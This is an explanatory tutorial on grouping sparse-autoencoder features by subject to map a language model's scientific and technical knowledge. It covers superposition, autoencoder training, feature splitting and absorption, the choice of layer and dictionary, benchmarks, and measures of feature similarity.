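# Clustering sparse-autoencoder features by subject to map a language model's scientific and technical knowledge

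## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what a subject map is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can describe. One feature may be active on passages about magnetic fields, another on the names of enzymes, and another on closing brackets. A large model yields thousands or millions of features, too many to read one at a time, so people sort them into groups. A subject map groups them by field of knowledge, such as physics, chemistry or signal processing. People often draw it as a two-dimensional picture with related features close together.

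The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network by finding out what each part does.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer puts out are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the layers all work on one running total per token, the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back:

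$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{after}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{before}} + g(\mathbf{x}_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector in the stream for one token and $g$ is the layer's computation, which in attention layers also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. The 2024 paper *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, some layers wrote information into a small part of the stream and later layers read it from there. A copy of the stream at a given layer is therefore a snapshot, for each token, of what the model has computed up to that layer.

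### Superposition

A neuron is a single number in such a list, in a layer whose design makes it meaningful to examine the numbers individually. Most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they would make poor points on a subject map because each would belong under several headings at once, four in this case.

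The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a property of the text as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the stronger the property. A space of $D$ dimensions can hold only $D$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to represent more properties, but then one active property looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference.

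Two dimensions can represent three properties well if the properties seldom occur together, which is what "sparse" means here. Suppose each property has its own unit vector in a plane, and the three vectors are 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two properties are present together, each with strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. This result identifies the right properties but gives only half their strength.

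Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern by training small networks on synthetic data with five properties of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. A network trained on properties that were usually present represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. Networks trained on rare properties represented more of them, not all at right angles. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so the rest of the method takes superposition as a working hypothesis.

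### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to recover the set from enough examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defines the task as finding a set of directions such that a sparse combination of them reconstructs each activation vector. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately with little computation. Bricken and colleagues also preferred it because a more powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model's own layers, which are about as simple as the autoencoder, cannot extract.

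The autoencoder has two halves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the activation of each feature:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

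In these equations $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector for one token, with $D$ numbers in it, after a rescaling that fixes its average size. $F$ is the number of features, and it is much larger than $D$. The number $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the encoder weights of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is a single number that shifts the threshold above which the feature becomes active. The list of all the $f_i$, most of them zero, is the sparse code. $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in proportion to its activation, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following loss small:

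$$L = \text{mean}\left( \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( f_1 \lVert \mathbf{d}_1 \rVert + \dots + f_F \lVert \mathbf{d}_F \rVert \right) \right)$$

The mean is over all the activation vectors in the training data, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a rougher reconstruction. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, which would not make the features any sparser.

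Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in a hundred thousand for the largest autoencoder. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a map made from these features cannot include whatever is in the rest.

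Later designs keep the overall plan but change how the encoder enforces sparsity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists about a dozen, including TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest activations, and JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero.

The set of all features of one autoencoder is its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. Each feature has two vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the 2023 Anthropic results on another small model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). The encoder vector is used to detect the feature without confusing it with its neighbours, while the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the activations. Maps built from geometry normally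 use the decoder vector scaled to length 1, called the feature's decoder direction.

### One feature, from tokens to label

Bricken and colleagues studied feature A/1/2937, one of 4,096 in a dictionary for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their autoencoder took the neurons' activations as input instead of the residual stream.

Researchers interpret a feature from a list of tokens and its activation on each one. Feature A/1/2937 is active on long uppercase strings of the letters A, T, C and G, the notation for DNA. To test this interpretation, the researchers wrote a simple statistical score for whether a string looks like a random sequence of those four letters. The score correlated at 0.8 with the feature's activation. All ten examples chosen at random from the feature's strongest range were DNA. Where the feature and the score disagreed, the score was nearly always wrong. It missed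 sequences containing a space, for instance. However, the feature is sometimes inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence.

The DNA feature's decoder direction is a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The neuron that contributes most to it has no DNA among its strongest examples, so inspecting neurons one by one would not have revealed this feature. Multiplying the direction through the model's remaining weights gives the feature's approximate effect on the next-token prediction, and the tokens it promotes most are fragments such as AGT and GCC. The autoencoder's training did not use those output weights, so the match between the text that activates the feature and the tokens it promotes is fairly good evidence that the model uses the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature with a correlation of 0.92.

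The activations of A/1/2937 suggest that it tracks the format of DNA sequences and helps to continue them, which a model could do without understanding genetics. Its label might still read "DNA sequences", and someone mapping features by label alone would file it under biology. Bricken and colleagues also picked this feature because it was easy to test, and most features do not respond to text as easy to identify as strings from a four-letter alphabet.

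Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so language models write the labels. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which researchers used GPT-4 to explain every neuron of the older GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. A second model, the explainer, receives passages of text with the activation on each token and returns a short description of what the unit responds to. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per feature: ten from the strongest activation range, two from each of twelve weaker ranges, five at random, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature appear in other contexts. They rounded activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9, listed the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and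 included eight explanations written by people as a guide. Many pipelines use only the top-activating texts, and the choice of evidence can change the label. Shu and colleagues show a feature whose sample text is about heat-modified starch in archaeological cooking pits, while the words it promotes are "food", "consumer" and "product". A label is a hypothesis about the feature, and the checking stage measures how often such hypotheses hold up.

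### Where subject maps came from

OpenAI's neuron study already included a kind of map. According to the description quoted in Willison (2023), OpenAI turned each written explanation into a vector with a text-embedding model, clustered the vectors, and asked GPT-4 to name the clusters, so the map depended entirely on the explanations used as labels. Anthropic's October 2023 visualization instead placed features by their decoder directions, without using labels.

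For that picture, Bricken and colleagues took all 4,096 features of the dictionary above and all 512 of a smaller one. They laid out the decoder directions on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep points that are close in a high-dimensional space close on the plane. They then used a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to mark out dense groups. In a companion picture, which added a dictionary of 16,384 features, the features for Arabic script formed a tight clump, as did those for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The small angles between related directions were a surprise, because the toy models had suggested that directions would spread out roughly evenly to limit interference.

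The main proposed explanation for why some features lie close together is that they have similar effects on the output. Features for different kinds of base64 string all make more base64 likely, so they push the model's activations in similar directions. Two features may therefore be close on a map because they help predict similar things, whether or not a person would put them in the same field.

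The study also included a rudimentary subject map for science. The 512-feature dictionary had three features for tokens in technical prose. In the larger dictionaries, these were replaced by more specific features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. One covered abstract algebra and topology and promoted "quotient" and "subgroup" after the word "the". Another covered gravitation and field theory and promoted "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

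Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2024 on a production model and looked closely at a few neighbourhoods, measuring closeness by the cosine similarity of decoder directions. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near one for the Golden Gate Bridge, followed by Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and then tourist attractions in France and Scotland further out. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature contained clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, immune responses and organ systems, with antibodies and vaccines in another direction. Features for legal and social immunity were at the edge of the same neighbourhood, well apart from these clusters. A neighbourhood around "inner conflict" did not divide cleanly, although different parts of it had different themes. In its summary for a general audience, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal organisation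 matches human notions of similarity "at least somewhat". That is a fair reading of these three neighbourhoods, but they were chosen for interest and don't show how well whole subjects separate from each other.

The methods of these two studies have since become routine. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) published an interactive map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. They used UMAP to lay out the map, hierarchical clustering to group the features and a language model to name the groups. Programming took up a large part of the map, which they attributed to the model's training data.

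### Three questions about a map

People use subject maps to ask which subjects have features, how those features are positioned relative to one another, and whether the model uses them together when it works something out. Each question requires different evidence.

Whether a concept has its own feature depends heavily on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Chemical elements that were mentioned often in the training text nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. A concept had about a 50% chance of having its own feature if it was mentioned roughly once every N tokens, where N is the number of working features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence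 that the model lacks the knowledge. The model may also express a concept by combining broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

The pictures show how the features are arranged. Features that are close together can belong to different subjects, as when the legal sense of "immunity" is next to the medical one.

Neither coverage nor closeness can establish whether the model uses features together. That takes an intervention, such as setting a feature to zero and measuring how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A subject map would split these between sport and geography.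 Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, and the Lakers and California features ranked just 70th and 97th by activation. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature hardly mattered. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the method gave less tidy results on other prompts. Extending this analysis from single prompts to the whole model is even harder. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference, which results from superposition, as a central obstacle.

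### The order of the work

Building and reading a subject map takes these steps:

1. Choose the layer of the model, the dictionary, and the text on which to record activations.
2. Measure how alike the features are, by their directions, their labels or their co-occurrence in text.
3. Group the features and name the groups after subjects.
4. Check the members of each group, one by one, against the subject.
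5. Compare the groups with what chance or the text alone would produce.
6. Look inside single subjects for finer structure.
7. Decide what the result shows about the model's knowledge.

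## Choosing the layer, the dictionary and the text

A subject map can only contain features from the dictionary behind it. Its shape therefore depends heavily on choices made before clustering: which layer of the model to read, how wide and how sparse to make the dictionary, what text to train it on, and what text to use when recording where each feature is active. Training a dictionary is expensive, so many people use a published one and accept the choices of the team that trained it.

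### The layer

Only attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into a token's residual stream. The token "cell" starts out as the same vector in a text about batteries and a text about living tissue, and the two vectors can differ only after attention has added information from earlier words. Early layers are therefore likely to give many features for single words and spellings, and middle layers to give more features for topics.

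Published examples fit this. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, numbered from 0. It found one feature at layer 0 for tokens that start with a lowercase "l", another at layer 0 for tokens that start with a capital "L", and one at layer 3 for variants of the word "short". The immunology neighbourhood in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, came from the middle of the model. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) found features for hydrogen chemistry and for the formation of supramolecular structures after the 24th layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, chosen as a representative mid-to-late layer.

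These examples come from different models and searches, so they don't measure how the share of topical features changes with depth. Chanin and colleagues searched for first-letter features and found them in the second half of the model too.

If a map pools features from several layers without removing near-duplicates, a tight cluster might be one concept repeated at several depths. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, met this repetition when they combined features from single-layer dictionaries as a starting point for autoencoders that span several layers. Their simplest method kept picking features from different layers that stood for more or less the same concept. To prevent this, they excluded the most similar features in later layers each time they picked one.

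### Width and feature splitting

Feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad one, also occurs outside technical prose. For example, the two features for "l" and "L" probably split from a single feature for the letter.

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a simple classifier that recognises a concept from the activations of just $k$ features. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ features makes the classifier much more accurate, the extra feature probably covers a part of the concept that the others miss. For the letter L, adding a second feature raised accuracy sharply.

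Suppose a dictionary has four chemistry features: acids, metals, polymers and reaction rates. A wider dictionary for the same layer splits each of them in two, giving eight: strong acids, weak acids, alkali metals, transition metals, natural polymers, synthetic polymers, the effect of temperature on reaction rates and the effect of catalysts. The chemistry cluster has doubled in size, but the model's knowledge of chemistry hasn't changed. If the new features divide up the same tokens as the old ones, the share of tokens with at least one active chemistry feature also stays the same. If it was 1% with the first dictionary, it is 1% with the second.

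Subjects may split at different rates as the dictionary gets wider, which would change their shares of the map. If chemistry goes from four features to eight while history stays at four, the two subjects look equal on the narrow dictionary's map, but chemistry looks twice as large on the wide one's. The share of tokens on which a cluster has any active feature is a steadier measure of its size than the number of features in it, although that share depends on the text.

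### Feature absorption

Splitting is a problem mainly because the broad feature often doesn't stay intact alongside the narrow ones. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some cases of a broad one, and the broad feature is then inactive on those cases even though they fit its label.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "metal" and "copper" as directions $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Copper is always a metal, so on a copper token the activation vector is $\mathbf{v}_0 + \mathbf{v}_1$. Two separate features can reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, or a single "copper" feature can do so alone if its decoder direction is a mixture of both:

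$$1 \cdot \mathbf{v}_0 + 1 \cdot \mathbf{v}_1 \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_0 + \mathbf{v}_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect. The left-hand one has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$ and the right-hand one about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the mixture, and the "metal" feature stays inactive on copper.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern with synthetic data. They trained a four-feature autoencoder on data containing four properties, whose directions were at right angles to each other. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow property occurred only together with a broad one, the narrow feature's decoder vector became the sum of both directions, and the broad feature was active only when the broad property occurred without the narrow one.

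They also traced a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a layer 3 feature is active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". The feature for the word "short" is active there instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

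Absorption can move two features closer together or further apart on a map, depending on how the map measures similarity. In the invented example, absorption raises the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of "copper" and "metal" from 0 to 0.71, so a map based on directions moves them closer together. But it also prevents the two features from being active on the same token, so a map based on same-token co-occurrence moves them apart. The effect on directions can be much weaker in practice. The real "short" feature had a similarity of just 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and its activation, about five times as strong as the main feature's, made up for the low similarity.

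Wider dictionaries tend to make absorption worse. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from a small first group of its features, and also from larger groups that include the first, which keeps some features broad. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 this way, but they list whether the design resolves splitting as an open question.

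Sparsity matters as well as width, and is usually measured by L0, the average number of active features per token. In the first-letter tests, features from low-L0 dictionaries tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while features from high-L0 dictionaries caught more but gave more false alarms. On a subject map, a low L0 would probably leave gaps in broad features, and a high L0 would probably make features harder to assign to one subject. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

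### Why a general dictionary misses rare technical concepts

A feature useful on one token in ten million hardly changes the mean loss, so training uses the available features for more common patterns. The model may still have learned the concept, as with the London boroughs. A dictionary trained on general web text will therefore have few features for specialised chemistry or physics, and a map made from it will understate the model's knowledge of those subjects.

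In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to fix this without a larger dictionary. They started from a public dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2B. The dictionary's developer had trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a search query to collect 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, then continued training the dictionary on that text. As a control, they continued training the original dictionary on OpenWebText as a whole.

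They then replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics papers. The physics dictionaries did better than the control at a similar L0. Searching for related text by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, particularly when the test text was in another format.

To check whether rare concepts had features, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each feature most promotes. The physics dictionary's lists included a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them technical terms. This mainly tests vocabulary, since a feature can promote a rare term without representing the concept. Labels for the physics features predicted activations no better than labels for the control's features. The physics labels became more accurate when the researchers changed the loss to give most weight to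 the worst-reconstructed examples, which produced broader features.

The same study tested specialised dictionaries on a classifier that predicted a person's profession from a biography but had wrongly learned to rely on gender. Switching off gender-related features raised accuracy for the group with the least accurate predictions to 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier narrowed the gap between the two types of dictionary to half a percentage point.

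Continued training may hardly change the features, which makes it less useful for mapping. One test used the same layer of Gemma 2B and textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college physics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. A general dictionary reconstructed the subject better after continued training, but its features pointed in nearly the same directions as before and had the same strongest examples, so they would have received the same labels. Small new dictionaries that learned only what the general one had failed to reconstruct gave rarer and more novel features. Two people rated mathematics and biology features without knowing which dictionaries they came from. They scored features from these new dictionaries as more specific to the subject than features from small dictionaries trained directly on the textbooks, and marked 22 of 200 as particularly nice, against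 7 from the directly trained ones. The directly trained dictionaries preserved the model's predictions slightly better, so the best method depends on the purpose.

Koriagin and colleagues developed the same idea with far more text. They freeze a general dictionary and train a second, much smaller one to predict the first one's error $\mathbf{r}$ on text from a single field:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

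Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the general reconstruction and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the output of the small dictionary, which has 1,024 features and uses an average of five per token during training. On chemistry text, the general dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B explained 57.1% of the variance in the activations. Adding the small dictionary, trained on a billion tokens, raised this to 71.6%, while the variance explained on general text changed only from 71.9% to 71.7%. Retraining the whole dictionary on chemistry raised the variance explained to 83.7% on chemistry text but lowered it to 44.8% on general text. But when trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the small dictionary could reduce the variance explained on general text by as much as 31%.

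The additional features seem to be new. The closest feature in the general dictionary to "hydrogen chemistry" was about personal relationships, and the closest to "oxygen in chemical contexts" was about numerical thresholds. In a two-dimensional plot, the chemistry features formed a compact cluster apart from the general ones. This separation is weak evidence about the model, because it could arise simply from training a separate dictionary on the general dictionary's reconstruction errors on chemistry text. Adding 1,024 chemistry features also necessarily enlarges chemistry on the map, so a comparison of subject sizes should leave them out.

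Training a dictionary on more text from the same general source may not improve it much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries for Qwen3-8B trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. In one design with about 64,000 features, the score for predicting activations from feature labels was 0.852 after 5 million randomly chosen tokens and 0.866 after 500 million. The absorption score was worse after the longer training. Dictionaries with similar scores can still contain different features, which matters when testing whether clusters reflect the model.

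### The text for recording activations

The text used to record activations can differ from the text used to train the dictionary. A feature that is never active on the recorded text has no examples to label it from and no co-occurrences with other features. One of the mathematics features from the textbook experiment, for associativity, was not active anywhere on the OpenWebText sample, so a map recorded on that sample would have omitted it. Recording only on chemistry papers, on the other hand, makes general features for measurement or citation look like chemistry features. A mixture of general text and text from each subject, in known proportions, limits both problems. Filtering the features to one subject comes later, when the aim is to map the structure within that subject.

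The recording should leave out tokens that the dictionary did not learn from, because feature activations on them are unreliable. Alibaba's Qwen Team filtered extremely large activation vectors, which occur especially on the first token of a text, out of the training data for its collection of dictionaries (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the team did not specify its exact threshold, and Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope instead exclude the markers for start, end and padding.

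### Open dictionaries in 2026

Three large collections cover Google's and Alibaba's open models.

| Collection | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | All for 2B and 9B | About 16,000 to 1 million | Varies |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | All | About 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2, wider set | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Four per model | About 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
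| Qwen Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

Llama Scope, from Fudan University, does the same for Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their labels, hosts most of these collections. By November 2026 it also listed sparse autoencoders by individual researchers for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also had a set made to study feature splitting in the much older GPT-2 Small.

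The training text for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope is proprietary, so outsiders can't count how often a technical term occurred in it or tell whether a feature is missing because the term was rare. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. These dictionaries were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Six of the seven models in Qwen Scope are base models, which have no chat training.

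The model page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, at a layer 25%, 50%, 65% or 85% of the way through the model. For a subject map, the layers at 50% and 65% look like the best places to start.

### How far benchmarks help

SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores a dictionary on eight measures, which cover how faithfully it reconstructs activations, how well labels predict when features are active, and how cleanly a few features isolate a concept. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, wider dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and labels, but in most designs they isolated concepts less well. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on most measures of isolation despite slightly worse reconstruction. None of the eight measures tests whether features group by subject.

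Several of these scores are less reliable than they look. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated six of the evaluations on the same dictionary, followed dictionaries through training, and used synthetic data in which the true features are known. Scores on two measures of isolation, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, could fall as a dictionary trained longer, and he advises against using them. The most reliable measure tested across 113 datasets whether a few features can identify a concept. When he trained four close variants of one design three times each, the top-scoring variant on several measures changed every time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, likewise consider benchmarks based on real language models too noisy to distinguish improved designs.

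Part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders depends on the two discredited measures. The absorption result does not, but Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. Benchmarks can rule out a poor dictionary, but they help little in choosing between two decent ones. A more direct check is to build the map at two widths for the same layer and see which clusters appear in both. The wider set of Gemma Scope 2 makes this easy.

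| Choice | Effect on the map | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Early layers favour words and spellings, middle layers topics | Clusters share a word or first letter but no subject |
| Width | More features, with more splitting and usually more absorption | A cluster grows in the wider dictionary but covers the same tokens |
| Sparsity (L0) | Low values leave gaps, high values blur features | Broad features are inactive on obvious cases, or active on unrelated text |
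| Training text | Rare concepts have no features of their own | The model answers questions on a topic that has no features, and reconstruction is poor there |
| Recording text | Decides which features have examples and co-occurrences | Many features are never active, or general features fill a subject cluster |

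## Measuring how alike two features are

Algorithms that group features need a number for each pair, high if the two features are alike and low if they aren't. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so a computer has to calculate the number without a person reading any examples. It can compare the features' decoder directions, the texts in which they are active, their labels, or their effects on the model's output. Each choice gives a different map and changes what a cluster means.

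### Decoder directions

The usual measure of the angle between two decoder directions is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors with the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, and equals the dot product if both vectors have length 1. It takes the least compute of the four options because it needs only the dictionary's weights, not any text.

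A low cosine similarity may still be meaningful. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The similarity of 0.12 between the "short" feature and the "starts with S" direction is therefore well above chance, even though the angle between them is 83 degrees. Real features are not spread evenly through the space, so other pairs in the same dictionary are a better baseline than random vectors.

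Features that cluster together because their directions are similar add nearly the same thing to the activations. They may be fragments of a split feature, or features that make the same next words more likely. These clusters match subjects only if the features for a subject, such as physics, have directions that share some component.

The angles also depend on the scale of each activation axis, which training does not determine. Stretching a model's final activations along one axis and shrinking the matching output weights by the same factor changes the angles but leaves every prediction the same. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) acknowledges this problem but defends cosine similarity on the grounds that training often produces a space in which ordinary angles are meaningful. It also notes that in Meta's Llama models, cosine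 similarity captured meaning about as well as the causal inner product, an alternative measure that places concepts at right angles if they can vary independently.

### Co-occurrence in text

To measure co-occurrence, researchers cut text into blocks and record which features are active in each one, usually ignoring activations below a threshold. For features $i$ and $j$, let $n_{11}$ be the number of blocks with both active, $n_{10}$ the number with only $i$, $n_{01}$ the number with only $j$, and $n_{00}$ the number with neither. Let $N$ be the total number of blocks, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ the numbers in which each feature is active. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five measures built from these counts:

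$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,n_{11}}{n_i + n_j}$$

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{n_{11}}{\min(n_i, n_j)} \qquad \text{simple matching} = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{N}$$

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i \,(N - n_i)\, n_j \,(N - n_j)}}$$

The measures can disagree about which features belong together. In an invented example with 1,000 blocks of text, a "magnetic field" feature is active in 100 blocks and an "electric current" feature in 80, with both active in 40. A "textbook tone" feature, a generic one for explanatory prose, is active in 600 blocks, including 90 of the 100 with "magnetic field".

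| | Magnetic field and electric current | Magnetic field and textbook tone |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 40 | 90 |
| Only magnetic field | 60 | 10 |
| Only the other feature | 40 | 510 |
| Neither | 860 | 390 |
| Jaccard | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Dice | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0.20 |

For the two physics features, phi is

$$\frac{40 \times 860 - 60 \times 40}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 80 \times 920}} = \frac{32{,}000}{81{,}388} \approx 0.39$$

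The numerator equals $N$ times the difference between the observed number of shared blocks and the number expected by chance. If "magnetic field" and "electric current" were unrelated, they would share about 8 blocks (100 × 80 / 1,000), so the observed 40 is five times the chance level. "Magnetic field" and "textbook tone" would share 60 by chance, so the observed 90 is only one and a half times the chance level.

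The overlap coefficient does not correct for chance and divides by the count of the rarer feature, so a feature that is active almost everywhere scores high with everything. On this measure, "textbook tone" is closer to "magnetic field" than "electric current" is, so it would end up in the physics cluster. It would probably score just as high with features from chemistry and biology, and could merge all three subjects into one group. Real dictionaries contain features that are active on much of the text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. Overlap is more useful for finding hierarchies, because it reaches 1 when a narrow feature is active only in blocks where a broad one is active.

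Simple matching has a different fault. It counts the blocks where neither feature is active as agreement. Two unrelated features that are each active in 10 blocks, never together, would agree on 980 blocks out of 1,000, for a score of 0.98. That is higher than the 0.90 for the two physics features. Simple matching is a poor choice here because nearly all features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive nearly all the time.

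Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. Phi corrects for chance, but it can't come close to 1 if one feature is much more common than the other. Even if "textbook tone" were active in all 100 of the "magnetic field" blocks, phi would reach only 0.27. A broad physics feature could therefore look only loosely related to the narrower physics features it covers.

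These five measures throw away how strongly each feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, keep that information by taking the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across inputs:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{mean}(f_i f_j)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(f_i^2)\;\text{mean}(f_j^2)}}$$

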